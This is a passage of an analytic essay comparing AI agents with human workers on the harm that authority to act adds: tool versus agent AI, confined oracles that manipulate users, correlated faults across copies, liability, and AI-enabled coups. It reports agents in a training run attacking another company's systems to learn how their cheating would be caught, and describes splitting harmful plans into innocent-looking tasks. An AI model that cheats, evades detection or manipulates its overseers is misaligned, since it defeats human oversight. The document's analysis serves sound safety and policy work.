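One reply is that Grace picked the wrong organisations. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* argues that the largest risks should come from the most powerful organisations, and the US and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any company. Governments are a much less reassuring precedent, since they have killed millions of people and built enough nuclear weapons to kill most of humanity. Another reply, from *Can't we limit damage from AI systems in the same ways we limit damage from companies?*, is that AI systems could become much more powerful than corporations very quickly, perhaps by coordinating among themselves. Laws that restrain companies might not restrain such systems.

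Grace's comparison with corporations was about extinction, and it is less helpful to the access argument when the question is ordinary harm. Narayanan and Kapoor list American industries in which competition reduced safety, including steamboats, mining, meatpacking and clothing. In each case, this ended once regulation made companies bear the cost of poor safety. The rules included inspections, standards and liability, and many applied to the company as an actor, whatever machines it used. Corporations are therefore a precedent for a new kind of actor that added harm for decades before society learned to manage it with rules made for it.

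Both sides also tend to overlook that an AI agent can carry out a corporation's instruction without an employee who could refuse or go to prison for it. Before AI agents, nearly everything a corporation did went through such an employee.

### Tools, agents and oracles

Other people think authority matters little because an AI system that can only talk will get people to act for it, which makes withholding authority nearly useless. This view is hard to reconcile with the access argument. If ordinary limits hold against a capable AI system, they should also hold when it works through people, but if it can persuade people to bypass them, limiting its tools doesn't keep anyone safe.

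The debate goes back to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* that developers could build "tools" instead of "agents". His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. An agent would work out the best action and then carry it out. Karnofsky thought a very advanced AI system could work like the map, showing its plan, the likely consequences and some alternatives so that a person could decide what to do.

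Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute that Karnofsky was criticising, answered in *Reply to Holden on "Tool AI"* (2012). He argued that a driver can judge a suggested route because everyone knows what a good route is, but a plan from a system much cleverer than its user may be too complicated to check. In that case, showing the plan to the user before carrying it out adds little safety. A tool that explains its plans well would also need some model of how its user will react to an explanation, which would bring it closer than a map to influencing the user.

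*Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, examines the most restricted case, an "oracle" that only answers questions. They considered isolating the machine physically, restricting what it may answer and resetting it between questions. Even with such precautions, the oracle could manipulate the people who talk to it into helping it. They concluded that an oracle might well be safer than an unrestricted AI system but would still be potentially dangerous. People sometimes take the paper to show that confinement is pointless, which is a stronger claim than it makes.

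In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that even if AI tools are safer than agents, people will turn them into agents because waiting for a human is slow and expensive. Branwen also argued that systems that choose their own actions, including which data to look at and what to compute, should learn and reason better. The economic argument has held up well, judging by the habits of experienced Claude Code users. But Branwen's argument is about whether people will keep withholding authority, and it doesn't show that withholding authority is ineffective while they do.

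Grace points out that a person who multiplies quickly in their head has an advantage over someone with a calculator when buying groceries, but hardly any when buying a house, because fetching the calculator takes so little of the total time. By the same reasoning, agents should have their largest advantage over people with AI tools in brief, fast tasks, and a smaller one in large, slow decisions. A reader commented on her essay that if AI is better than a human, two AI systems together will beat a human and an AI system. That may be true where the human only slows things down, but it doesn't follow where the human catches errors that both AI systems miss.

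### Persuading people and paying them

How much an AI system can achieve by talking to people depends partly on how persuasive it is. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They didn't count experiments in which people merely changed an opinion or gave up a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give to charity anyway. AI Futures Project sees no reason for persuasion to be limited to the human level, given how much more persuasive some people are than others, and this seems right. But an AI system rarely has to persuade people to act against their interests to get an errand done, because it can pay them.

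Some businesses now let AI agents hire people. Bhatt describes one, RentAHuman, through which agents book people for jobs such as photographing a school building, putting up signs on a campus or visiting a new restaurant to report on the food. Agents also get unpaid help from people. One user's OpenClaw agent reportedly called more than 80 restaurants and asked whoever answered about ingredients.

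Unlike Armstrong's oracle, these agents already have executive authority, because they must be able to send messages and spend money on their own to hire someone. *Three Notions of “Power”* describes bargaining power as the ability to get others to give you things in trade, which in practice mostly means having money. A chatbot with no account has no bargaining power and can only influence the person talking to it. The existence of RentAHuman therefore shows that a small amount of authority can have far-reaching effects, but not that a system without any authority can have them.

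### What a human intermediary adds

Having a person carry out an AI system's actions adds a delay that prevents some harms but makes little difference to others. If someone has to read a trading suggestion and tap a button, the order goes out seconds or minutes later, which rules out any strategy that depends on milliseconds. The delay is also too long for braking a car. But an agent that needs a photograph of a building can usually wait a few hours for someone to take it.

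Cost matters most when there is a lot to do. Suppose a clerk at the payments company earns $20 an hour and takes two minutes to make each payment that an AI system recommends. Making 10,000 payments a month costs about $6,700 in wages, and making 50,000 would cost about $33,000. That expense gives the company a reason not to raise the volume carelessly, and a cheap agent removes that reason. For a single errand, such as putting up one sign, the wage is hardly an obstacle.

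How likely a person is to refuse a job depends on what they can see of the scheme. Suppose an agent needs ten different people to do one job each. If someone declines, it asks someone else, but if anyone reports it, the scheme ends. If the jobs look innocent, and 80% of the people asked agree, 18% decline and 2% report it, the agent has about a 78% chance of completing all ten. If the jobs are obviously criminal, and 20% agree, 60% decline and 20% report it, the chance falls to about one in a thousand. These percentages are invented, and real ones would vary a great deal by task. The chance falls because more people report the agent, since a refusal only delays it as long as it can find someone else to ask.

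An agent with bad instructions would therefore do best to split a harmful plan into pieces that each look innocent. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an AI model can't recognise a phishing campaign from one harmless-looking request, and the same limit applies to people. Someone who photographs a school for a stranger can't tell whether the picture is for a repair estimate or a burglary. Human criminals have always been able to deceive couriers and odd-job workers this way, so the agent's main advantage is that it can recruit them with less effort.

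Having a person approve an agent's actions also means someone can be held legally responsible, though it may be the wrong person. Bhatt notes that OpenAI's shopping agent, Operator, chose the goods but handed control back to the user at the checkout. When an agent ranks job applicants and a manager approves its first choice, the manager may face the discrimination claim. Bhatt argues that developers use such confirmations to shift risk onto users, and wants the developer to remain accountable. He also warns that an overloaded content moderator may approve posts by default. The review would then still add delay and require wages, but it would lose most of its protective value.

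## Speed, copies and shared faults

A person and an AI agent with identical permissions can do very different amounts of damage, even if each of their actions is equally likely to be wrong. The agent may act too fast for anyone to stop it. Its owner can run thousands of copies, all of which may have the same fault, and what one copy learns can quickly reach the others. None of this requires the agent to be malicious or unusually clever. People can also act quickly, work in large numbers, and share faults and knowledge to some extent, so the additional harm depends on how much greater these effects are with an AI system.

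### Speed

The loss from a fault grows until someone stops it:

loss = actions per hour × average loss per action × hours until someone stops it

Suppose a corrupted supplier list sends every payment at the payments company to the wrong account, losing $1,000 each time, and a manager notices after two hours. The five clerks together make about 60 payments an hour, so they would lose about $120,000. An agent that makes one payment a second would lose $7.2 million in the same time. The manager would have to stop the agent within two minutes to limit the loss to $120,000.

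The bank's daily cap would limit each day's loss to $500,000 for both the agent and the clerks. If each payment is for $1,000, the agent reaches the cap in just over eight minutes and the clerks reach it in just over eight hours. Only the clerks work slowly enough for the manager to stop the payments before the loss reaches the cap.

Before someone can stop a fault, they have to notice something odd, decide that it is really wrong and find out how to stop it. A faster agent doesn't shorten any of these steps. According to an essay from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025), AI companies use monitors that call for a human to intervene when an agent crosses a threshold. These monitors help people notice faults, but unless they also pause the agent, the loss keeps growing while the person reads the alert.

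AI agents bring speed to work that only people used to do, such as reading invoices or repairing a live system, where the existing checks assume a human pace. Ordinary trading software was already fast enough to ruin the broker Knight Capital in 2012. A language model that takes a few seconds to produce each request is slow by comparison, so an agent may add no speed if the baseline is older software.

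### How copies turn rare errors into large losses

Running many copies of an AI agent raises the total number of actions per hour, even if no single copy is fast. If the copies' errors are independent, the total loss grows but stays predictable, because when one copy does unusually badly, the others usually don't. The total is much harder to predict when many copies fail together because they share a fault, which is called correlated failure.

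We can measure the effect with one extra number, r, the correlation between errors in any two payments. It is 0 if an error in one payment tells us nothing about the others, and 1 if either all the payments fail or none do. Score each payment 1 if it goes wrong and 0 if it doesn't. With an error rate of p, a payment's score has a variance of p(1−p), and any two payments have a covariance of rp(1−p). The variance of the total is the sum of n variances and n(n−1) covariances:

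variance of the number of errors = np(1−p)(1 + (n−1)r)

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and shows roughly how far a typical month is from the average. The table gives it for 10,000 payments a month, using invented values of r.

| Who makes the payments | Error rate | r | Average errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks with independent errors | 0.2% | 0 | 20 | 4.5 |
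| Agent with independent errors | 0.05% | 0 | 5 | 2.2 |
| Agent with a shared fault | 0.05% | 0.1 | 5 | 71 |
| Clerks with a weakly shared fault | 0.2% | 0.025 | 20 | 71 |

A standard deviation of 71 around an average of 5 may look odd, because the number of errors can't fall below zero. It means that most months have few errors or none and a rare month has a great many. One pattern that fits is a fault that does nothing in 199 months out of 200 and makes one payment in ten fail in the remaining month. About 1,000 payments then go wrong together, and the company loses $1 million. (The formula gives only the size of the spread, so other patterns would fit too.)

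The agent still averages 5 errors a month, costing $5,000, so its marginal harm remains −$15,000 a month. But its tail loss, the size of the rare worst outcomes, is far larger than that of clerks who err independently. Those clerks are practically certain never to make 1,000 errors in a month. A company with $300,000 in reserve could employ them indefinitely, but with the agent it has about a 26% chance of a ruinous month within five years.

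The danger is also hard to detect beforehand. A one-year trial of this agent has a 94% chance of showing no errors. By the same arithmetic, 10,000 of its payments give about as much information about its error rate as ten independent payments would. A company that treats the payments as independent will therefore be much too confident in its estimate of that rate.

### What an automatic stop catches and misses

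If the company's software detects each error at once and halts all payments after the 50th in a month, the loss in the bad month falls from $1 million to $50,000, and the agent's average loss falls from $5,000 a month to $250. The clerks would hardly ever trigger the stop, because 50 errors is almost seven standard deviations above their average. For a fault like this one, a simple counter removes most of the tail loss, and nobody needs to understand the model to use it.

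The weak point is the assumption that the software detects errors at once. If suppliers take ten days to complain and the agent spreads its payments evenly over the month, about 380 payments have gone wrong by the time the counter reaches 50. If the agent makes all the month's payments on the first day, the counter stops none of the wrong ones. A counter also ignores the size of errors, so it would allow a single wrong payment of $1 million.

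Stopping the system can also do harm. Nine in ten payments were still correct in the bad month, and the suppliers who were being paid correctly now have to wait too. The delay is tolerable for invoices, but a driverless car can't safely stop just anywhere.

A stop triggered by one company's error count also can't detect a fault spread over many companies. If 1,000 companies use the same agent and a fault causes 40 errors at each, no company reaches the 50 errors that trigger a stop, but together they lose $40 million. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats one faulty agent as a problem for the firm that uses it, and many agents built on one model as a problem for financial stability.

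Insurers have a similar worry because they rely on different customers' claims being mostly unrelated. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that many businesses depend on a handful of model providers, and that withdrawing a widely used model could change the risks at all of them at once. A new model could do the same by giving agents new capabilities, even if it had no flaws.

### Do different models share faults?

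A company could try to avoid shared faults by using models from several developers, but this works only if the models fail on different tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two large sets of multiple-choice results. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one set, against the 33% expected from random guessing. In the other set, which covered 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, against an expected 13%.

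Models from the same company shared more errors, as expected. More worryingly, pairs of more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

Copies of a single model make even more similar errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 fairly small open models to estimate quantities that people can only guess at roughly, and collected 2.5 million answers. Across questions, errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two copies of one model and 0.59 between two different models. Averaging the answers of 30 copies reduced the typical error by only 1.7% compared with a single copy.

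The 0.91 figure applies to copies that answer the same question, whereas agents at a payments company process different invoices, so it would be wrong to use it in the payments formula. Once Fortuna and Bertalanič accounted for which question was asked, the copies' remaining errors were essentially unrelated. For payments to fail together, something in the invoices, such as a bank's new number format or an attacker's hidden instruction, has to trigger the same weakness. The value of r therefore depends on how similar the tasks are as well as on the model, and a company can't take it from a benchmark.

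Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied shared errors in trading in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value. The remaining parts were more strongly correlated between more capable models, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. They calculated that averaging across an unlimited number of such models would still leave about half of a single model's variance, because averaging removes only the independent part.

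They also simulated a market in which AI agents gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. With good information, more agents kept the price closer to its true value. When every agent read the same false commentary, the price error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. This shows that the same correlation among agents can help or harm, but the simulation didn't compare them with humans who had the same tools. Human traders who read eight unanimous but false reports might well have sold too.

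### People fail together too

People can fail in correlated ways without intending to, though some writers treat correlated failure as something new. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) claims that correlated behaviour by humans is always intentional and that competition deters it. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) contradicts the claim about intention. In their experiment, 27 students at two universities separately wrote the same program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor.

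Engineers hoped that several separately written programs could vote on each answer and cancel out one another's faults. Knight and Leveson ran each student's program on a million random tests. In 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together, about ten times as many as independent errors would have produced. About half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, several students overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. They made the same mistakes because they found the same parts of the problem difficult, not because they copied from each other.

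In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using the same specification and the same number of tests, one million. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and obtained 48 programs good enough to include. Two or more programs failed in 429 of the tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs' errors were independent.

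That is 3.7 times the expected number, a lower ratio than the students'. The ratio depends heavily on the mix of programs, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that the agents share fewer faults. Among the agents' programs in Pascal, the language the students used, the ratio was 155.

Of the agents' 48 programs, 27 passed every test, compared with 6 of the students' 27. When two agents' programs from different tools both failed, they failed exactly the same tests in 87 of 158 pairs. No two of the students' failing programs even had the same number of failures. Many agents had mistakenly used the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

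This is one small task, and the 1986 specification may have been in the models' training data, but it is the closest thing to a same-tools comparison of shared faults. As in the payments example, there were fewer errors on average, but more of them were shared. Having different programs vote in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131.

Outside the laboratory, people share much more than a specification. Clerks attend the same training, follow the same manual and use the same accounting software, and the corrupted supplier list would mislead all five of them. Because the clerks make four times as many errors as the agent, an r of only 0.025 gives them the same standard deviation as the agent has with 0.1, as the last row of the payments table shows. Assuming that people err independently will therefore exaggerate the marginal harm of the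 AI system.

### Many firms using one algorithm

A shared algorithm can do harm even in normal operation. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that each want to hire one person from the same list of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either evaluator. The firms hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

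If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second has to take the algorithm's second choice. If both firms use their own human evaluators, the second firm gets a fresh opinion on everyone who is left, which may correct a mistake in the first firm's ranking. Under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better using the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet the two firms together hire worse people than they would with human evaluators.

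The theorem shows that this can happen, but not that it is common. It happens only when the algorithm is just modestly better than the evaluators, because a nearly perfect one would find the two best candidates. Later work suggests the losses are limited. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) finds modest losses when firms can choose rationally whether to adopt the shared technology, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models.

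Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés and 20 language models. Among the markets that used AI, firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best with the latest models from different companies. Those models shared more errors than a random selection did, but their greater accuracy outweighed this. The simulation also showed that losses can be concentrated on particular people. When 20 firms each interviewed their top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with an expected 0.3% if each firm had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable.

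None of these results depends on the system having authority to act, because a manager who always follows the algorithm's ranking makes the same choices as an agent that sends the offers itself. Giving the system that authority adds to the harm only where the manager would have noticed a mistake.

### Pooling what the copies learn

A clerk who discovers a new kind of forged invoice can warn a few colleagues over lunch. An agent that discovers one can warn every other copy at the company through a shared file, and the developer can include the warning in an update for all its customers. Errors can spread the same way, so if one copy wrongly records a fraudulent supplier as genuine, the others may pay it too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent can accept another's mistake as valid and pass it on, often with broader consequences at each step, and warns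 that agents built on the same model are less able to catch such mistakes.

Discussion among copies of a model does not reliably correct their mistakes. Fortuna and Bertalanič had copies of the same model compare answers and revise them over three rounds. Their disagreement fell by 93%, but the error they shared hardly changed. Agreement among 30 such agents is therefore weak evidence that they are right, though a manager might reasonably find it reassuring.

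Pooling also makes deliberate attacks more effective. If each of 1,000 copies has an independent 0.1% chance of finding a way into a network, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and it can then share the method with the rest. Human intruders could pool discoveries too, but few gangs have a thousand members, and the members may not trust one another.

The best argument for shared software is that a shared fault can be repaired everywhere at once. The agent's 1,000 wrong payments have one cause, which a single update can remove from every copy, as happens in robotaxi recalls. Twenty slips by clerks may each have a different cause, and a reminder to be careful fixes none of them permanently. Over many years, such updates could make a fleet much safer than any group of people.

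But someone has to find the cause first, and simple corrections don't fix some faults. When Fortuna and Bertalanič adjusted their models' estimates using questions with known answers, they removed the overall bias but not the errors on particular questions. An update also reaches every copy at once, so a bad one creates a new shared fault. Most importantly, a repair prevents only future losses. That helps greatly with small, frequent faults such as a misread date, but it does little for a company that the initial $1 million loss has bankrupted.

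### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the risks to people increase as they give up more control. The four researchers, from the AI company Hugging Face, rank systems on five levels. At the first level, a model's output has no effect on what a program does next. At the second, the model chooses which path the program takes, at the third it selects tools, and at the fourth it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code beyond any limits set in advance. The researchers think nobody should build systems at this level.

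They reached this conclusion by reviewing AI products and earlier research and considering how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy, safety and trust. They found both benefits and risks for some values, such as efficiency, but found that risks to safety, security and privacy grow with autonomy. They saw no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, and preferred systems that leave people some control.

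As in much of the writing on AI agents, they compare AI systems with one another, not with people. Several of their examples are much weaker when the comparison is with a human who has the same tools. They warn that an agent connected to a bank account could empty it, and that one with access to phone conversations and social media could publish intimate information. A human assistant with the same access could do both. They define their top level by the ability to write and run new code, which programmers do every day.

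Other risks on their list are partly specific to AI agents. An outsider could hijack an agent and make it hand over confidential data. Fraudsters trick employees into doing this too, but they have to persuade each one, whereas an instruction that works on one copy of an agent will probably work on many others. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that errors can accumulate over a series of steps. People make such errors too, but they usually work slowly enough for someone to intervene.

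They argue that people are more likely to trust a system when it is wrong if it is usually right, and this may be their most important point about authority to act. The agent in the payments example would probably get through a year's trial without an error, and the company would then have good reason to remove its checks on the agent. A clerk with the same record would earn the same trust, but copies of the agent could also be making payments at a thousand other companies.

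Mitchell and colleagues count inconsistency as a risk that grows with autonomy, which is fair for a single agent. In a large fleet, some variation between copies can be useful, because copies that vary are less likely to make the same error at the same time.

They support their conclusion with a nuclear false alarm. In 1980, computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. This is good evidence against acting on a single unchecked signal when the result could be nuclear war. It is weaker evidence that a human must do the checking, because a person who could see only the faulty display might have believed it, and an AI system with access to the other sensors might have caught the error. The protection came from a second source of information that did not share the fault, and from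 having enough time to consult it.

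## Punishment, responsibility and refusal

Clerks at the payments company rarely steal, although the bank's daily cap would let them take millions. Most would think it wrong, and the others may fear prison or struggling to find another bookkeeping job after a theft conviction. A large fraud may also need help from a colleague, who may call the police. These restraints act on the person rather than the tools, so an AI agent does not acquire them by being given a clerk's login.

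Reputation carries over fairly well to AI agents. A developer whose agent misbehaves loses customers, and because all copies share the same model, one copy's misconduct is stronger evidence about the rest than one clerk's theft is about other clerks. But that record becomes much less useful whenever the developer releases a new model. Developers also train models to refuse some requests, which may be a counterpart to conscience. The fear of punishment and the need for other people's help are harder to replace.

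### The economics of deterrence

Deterrence is restraint that comes from the actor's fear of punishment or loss. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed to analyse crime as an ordinary choice, without special theories of the criminal's psychology or inherited traits. In the simplest version, a person offends when

gain > probability of being caught × penalty

Suppose a clerk could steal $50,000, and prison and a ruined career would be as bad for the clerk as losing $400,000. If the chance of being caught is 50%, the expected penalty is $200,000, which is more than the clerk would gain. The theft is worthwhile only if the chance is below one in eight. Most clerks would not steal even then, so this calculation best describes the minority whose conscience wouldn't stop them.

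The formula also applies to carelessness. A clerk who skips a check gains a few minutes and risks a reprimand or dismissal. This use probably matters more for AI agents, which do most of their harm by accident.

An agent doing the clerk's job has no career to ruin. The company can switch it off or retrain it, which prevents a repeat offence, as dismissing a thief does. But this deters the agent only if the prospect changes what the agent does beforehand. If the penalty is zero, the formula implies that an agent will offend whenever it has anything to gain. But an agent has no use for $50,000, so it lacks the usual motive for theft as well as the usual restraint, and a company that replaced its clerks with agents might well see less embezzlement.

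Training can create a substitute for the motive, because it rewards a model for completing tasks and breaking a rule is sometimes the quickest way to complete one. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports the policy researcher Soham Mehta's account of OpenAI agents attacking another company's systems during a training run. According to Mehta, the agents wanted to know how OpenAI was evaluating them because they feared it would detect their cheating. If Mehta is right, the risk of detection did not prevent the cheating and led to a second offence. People also commit new offences to cover up old ones, but this case is a reason not to assume that an agent with no job to lose will be open about its mistakes.

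### When the owner pays the penalty

If nobody can penalise the agent, the obvious alternative is to penalise its owner or developer. Employers are already liable for many of their employees' mistakes, so this part of deterrence survives when an agent replaces a clerk. But the company is then the only party with something to lose, whereas before the clerk had something to lose too. The company also has to act in advance, by choosing a model and setting limits, so it can't reconsider just before a payment as a nervous clerk can.

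A company that cares only about money will buy a safeguard when

cost of the safeguard < reduction in the damages it expects to pay

The payments agent's shared fault costs $1 million in one month out of 200, or $5,000 a month on average. The automatic stop would cut that average to $250 if it detected errors at once, so it would clearly be worth having at $2,000 a month. But if the suppliers bear the loss, the company may not buy it.

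| Situation | Expected damages without the stop | Expected damages with it | Company's saving | Worth $2,000 to the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers recover all their losses | $5,000 | $250 | $4,750 | Yes |
| Suppliers recover a fifth of their losses | $1,000 | $50 | $950 | No |
| Suppliers can recover everything, but the company has only $300,000 | $1,500 | $250 | $1,250 | No |

The last row is the most worrying because a bankrupt company can't pay more than it has. Liability therefore does least to deter rare, very large losses, which shared faults make more likely. The panel that Keith covered discussed mandatory insurance modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on compensation for nuclear accidents. An insurer that had to pay the whole $1 million would have a reason to insist on the stop.

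It also matters which company pays, because the customer decides what the agent may do but only the developer can change the model. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a large AI provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms give the developer less reason to fix faults, although they don't bind outsiders, such as suppliers, who never agreed to them.

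### The responsibility gap

Making the owner pay may be effective but still unfair. Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating instructions determine who was in control. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle normally is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

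Matthias thinks this division fails for machines that learn while they work. He imagines a Mars vehicle that learns from its camera which kinds of ground are easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator did not tell it to go there. The programmer chose a suitable algorithm and implemented it correctly, and the decision depended on images that the vehicle collected on Mars. The vehicle was not necessarily defective either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

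Human supervision would close the responsibility gap, but Matthias considers it impossible where the machine has better information than the supervisor or acts too fast for the supervisor to intervene. He also thinks society won't give up such machines, so it must either blame people for things they couldn't control or find a new way to assign responsibility.

The argument is strongest for machines that keep learning while in use. The UN rules for driverless cars already forbid software that modifies itself on the road. But a model that does not change can still surprise its developer, so the ban removes only part of the problem.

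A better reply is that a company can control a risk without being able to predict each accident. Another of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer couldn't have known who would be stranded or when, but it could have measured how often long waits occur and programmed a maximum wait. Matthias replies that statistics about a machine's general performance can't establish who is responsible for a particular error. That seems right about moral blame, but it is much less convincing about compensation, where we only need to decide who should bear the cost of a known risk.

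Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, develop this reply for the law. Many legal rules depend on what the actor intended, and they worry that AI could escape those rules because it has no intentions in the human sense. They want courts to apply objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would do, whatever the actor intended. The people and companies that design, deploy or use the system would be liable. A company might be liable because the agent acted on its behalf, because the company trained or supervised the agent badly, or because it offered others a system it should have known was dangerous.

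Ayres and Balkin drop the intention requirement because the law imposes it mainly to protect human freedom, and software has no such freedom. In the United States, for example, a politician who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, because people might otherwise be afraid to criticise politicians. Ayres and Balkin also hold that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. This is close to a legal version of the same-tools comparison, because the company owes the supplier the same care whether a human or an AI makes the payment.

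Objective standards work better for damages than for crimes. Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, and the panellists in Keith's report warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law. If an agent does something that would send a clerk to prison, there may therefore be nobody to prosecute. This is probably the hardest part of the responsibility gap to close. It also weakens deterrence, because a company can budget for damages in a way that an executive can't budget for prison. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes a set of factors for deciding when the law should treat an agent's conduct as intentional, without making the agent a legal person.

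Making AI agents legal persons would do little to deter harm, since an agent that owns nothing can't pay a fine. The law has recognised non-human persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. But as Shruti Rajagopalan argues in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), these persons have always acted through human officeholders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. Some AI agents have no such person behind them. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a proposal to classify AI systems the way medieval English law classified animals, by how dangerous they are and whether anyone answers for them. A dangerous dog had an owner to hold responsible, but people killed wolves because they had no owner.

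### Recent laws and rulings on AI agents

Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously, which is the simplest version of the responsibility gap. They may still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault.

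Much of the responsibility gap could return if developers can plead that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, argues that a new or obscure route to the harm should not excuse a developer. This seems sensible, because a company that gives an agent access to its bank account can foresee wrong payments even if it can't foresee what will cause them.

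Amazon won a temporary order against Perplexity, an AI company whose assistant visits Amazon's site for its users. In August 2026 a US appeals court overturned the order because Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal anti-hacking law (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person" and concluded that the users, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

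Much like the access argument, the ruling treats the agent as another tool that a person uses. But the judges decided only what "access" meant on the facts before them, and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for what its assistant does. They were also reluctant to expose users to criminal charges for using an agent, but noted that Amazon could still restrict them through its terms of service.

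Courts have been less willing to let a company disown what its AI system says. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes two examples. Air Canada lost a case in which it called its chatbot a "separate legal entity" after the chatbot promised a customer a discount. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, rejecting the defence that users could check them. Both cases concerned statements. Courts had barely begun to consider harm from agents' actions by October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* That month two US senators announced a bill that would expose the companies that build and run agents to civil and criminal liability for hacking.

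### Why large abuses of power need cooperation

Liability is of little use against a ruler who controls the courts. Rulers have a different weakness, which is that they need soldiers, officials and workers to carry out their orders, and some of these people may refuse. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

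1. Even dictators depend on many people, who can withhold their help.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems and robots could do these people's jobs.
3. Leaders could have the systems made loyal to themselves instead of to the law.
4. A leader could then seize power without persuading anyone else to take part.

The second step needs AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, and robots that can do a soldier's work. The third step is the most open to dispute, because Davidson and colleagues themselves do not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default. They expect pressure to make the systems follow the law. In one of the scenarios they use to defend the step, a government rushes robots into service during a military crisis. The robots are trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody has decided which comes first. Leaders also have ordinary reasons to want obedient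 systems, even if they have no plan to seize power.

In a more covert version of the argument, an executive at an AI company secretly has the company's systems trained to be loyal to the executive. If those systems help build the next generation, they could pass on the loyalty, which might eventually reach the systems used by the army. Someone relying on human conspirators would have to recruit each one and risk exposure every time.

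Replacing people who could refuse an order with AI systems is a good candidate for a harm that no human could cause with the same tools. A general needs a thousand people to fire a thousand rifles, but may need nobody to operate a thousand armed robots.

### The refusals of October 1973

Davidson and colleagues cite the Saturday Night Massacre as an example of officials refusing an order they thought wrong. In October 1973 the special prosecutor Archibald Cox was investigating the Watergate scandal and demanding recordings of President Richard Nixon's conversations. On 20 October Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss Cox. Richardson, who had promised the Senate that he would remove the prosecutor only for extraordinary misconduct, resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. The order then went to the next in line, Robert Bork, who believed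 the president was entitled to give it and dismissed Cox that evening.

The refusals therefore didn't save Cox's job, because Nixon needed only one willing official and the third obeyed. But they showed the country that the attorney general would rather leave office than carry out the order. After a public outcry, Nixon agreed within days to hand over the recordings, and a new special prosecutor took office less than two weeks after the dismissal. The House of Representatives began to consider impeachment. Nixon resigned the following August, after the Supreme Court had ordered him to surrender more recordings. Many other things contributed to his resignation, but the two officials' resignations made the dismissal far more damaging to him.

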